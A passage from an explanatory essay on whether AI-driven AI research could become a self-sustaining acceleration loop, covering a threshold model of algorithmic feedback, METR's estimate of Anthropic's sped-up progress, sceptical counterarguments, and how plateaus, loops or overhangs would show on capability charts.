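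A straight line also doesn't show that a jump is coming. The index averages many tests, so it can hide an abrupt change in one field. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, it rose at close to its usual rate, while AI systems went from finding old solutions to Erdős problems to proving new theorems.

### AI systems that do AI research

Pope conceded that AI systems could speed up progress by contributing to AI research. Their improvements would be a new stock of knowledge in the plainest sense, since every better training method helps to produce the next model. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, ask when such a loop would keep accelerating with no additional researchers or chips. In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

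*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

Here *a* is the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when existing algorithms are 1% more efficient and nothing else changes. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1 because the easy improvements are made first. *b* is the percentage by which AI capability rises when algorithms are 1% more efficient, and *c* is the percentage by which the search for better algorithms speeds up when AI is 1% more capable.

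With the invented values *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.5, the sum is 0.8. Efficiency keeps growing, but each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. If AI systems become twice as useful to researchers, so that *c* = 1, the sum is 1.1 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. This threshold is harder to reach than the one in the retention model because growth has to keep getting faster, whereas in the retention model it only has to continue rather than stop.

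Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI tools help engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over a year in which the index rises 15 points, a 9% gain per point would multiply research productivity by 3.6, and a 15% gain would multiply it by 8. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they think the actual gain per point has been rising.

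Even a loop above the threshold can stall. Suppose a training method has two stages that each account for half the cost, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they made that stage free, the method would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as whether a program runs faster. Testing a new network design may require an expensive training run, and the OpenAI figures suggest that experiments already take most of the R&D computing. The gains could also be narrow, with AI systems becoming superb at optimizing algorithms but improving less at medicine or management. That would partly support Pope, who expected gains from AI feedback to be less general than those from human culture.

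Measurements of Anthropic's pace of progress differ. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling. Later that autumn, METR published an investigation for which it had access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. According to Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, a post promoting a video for an advocacy group, Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pace could have doubled.

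METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration in late 2025, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. If so, Anthropic's pace would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. But Noahpinion points out in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that METR relied on Anthropic's own capability index and on data that outsiders can't see. The result also depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate.

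The pace can double even if the loop is still below the threshold. AI systems can make research much faster while spending on chips and staff also grows, and the acceleration could still fade if that spending levelled off. Conversely, in the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration. Companies that learn from one another's improvements can also form a self-amplifying loop together, even if none of them has one alone.

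The technologist Ramez Naam argued in September that no explosion was imminent. According to Noahpinion's summary, his reasons were that AI systems could automate only short stretches of research, that each further improvement is harder to find, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing, and that progress had not accelerated. METR's findings are strong evidence against the last reason, at least for Anthropic, but do little to weaken the others. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up but find that each unit of it now costs more, as we would expect if Naam is right about diminishing returns.

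Patel disagrees because he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition to a Millennium Prize problem in about three years by trying a huge number of promising ideas. The comparison works well for code that a computer can test in minutes, but less well for ideas that can be judged only by training a large model, because even a tireless researcher has to wait for the result.

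### What each would look like on a chart

GPT-6 Astra scored about 41 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. The table shows how long the next 41 points would take at different rates of progress.

| Speed compared with 15 points a year | Time for another 41 points |
|---|---|
| Half as fast | 5.5 years |
| The same | 2.7 years |
| Twice as fast | 16 months |
| 10 times as fast | 3 months |
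| 100 times as fast | 10 days |

If progress slowed to half speed and stayed there while computing budgets kept growing, that would be the plateau that the catch-up argument predicts. If the whole industry matched METR's estimate for Anthropic, the line would be twice as steep, which would be alarming but still a slope. The change in the bottom row is only a thousandth of Pope's factor for culture, but no index built from existing tests could measure it, because models would reach the top score on every test within days.

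A new overhang could produce something in between. If developers could recover everything they now lose in experiments, the gain would equal one to two years of progress in algorithms. Since algorithms are only part of what raises the index, that is at most 15 to 30 points. If the gain arrived in a single release, it would look like a jump about as large as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or somewhat larger. If it were spread over five years, it would add 3 to 6 points a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary research going well.

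On METR's chart, steady progress means a constant doubling time. If the time horizon doubled every four months from 16 hours, it would reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in 13 months. A self-sustaining research loop would make each doubling faster than the last, while a new overhang could raise the horizon tenfold between one release and the next. To tell these cases apart, METR would need many more tasks that take people weeks.

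OpenAI recently published another useful series, which shows how the perplexity of its pretrained models has fallen over time, and proposed using it to monitor the pace of progress. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average prediction error, so an error of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, as if the model were choosing among seven or eight equally likely tokens. If perplexity stopped falling while capabilities kept rising, the gains would probably be coming from practice, checked attempts or AI-made knowledge rather than closer imitation of people.

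The shape of the curve after a jump would also help identify its cause. Gains from a backlog would fade once models had absorbed it, and capability would go back to growing at roughly its old rate, from a higher level. A self-sustaining loop would keep speeding up progress even if companies stopped buying more chips. The two would look alike for the first few months, and with OpenAI tripling its computing budget in a single year, nobody can yet observe the loop with its inputs held constant.
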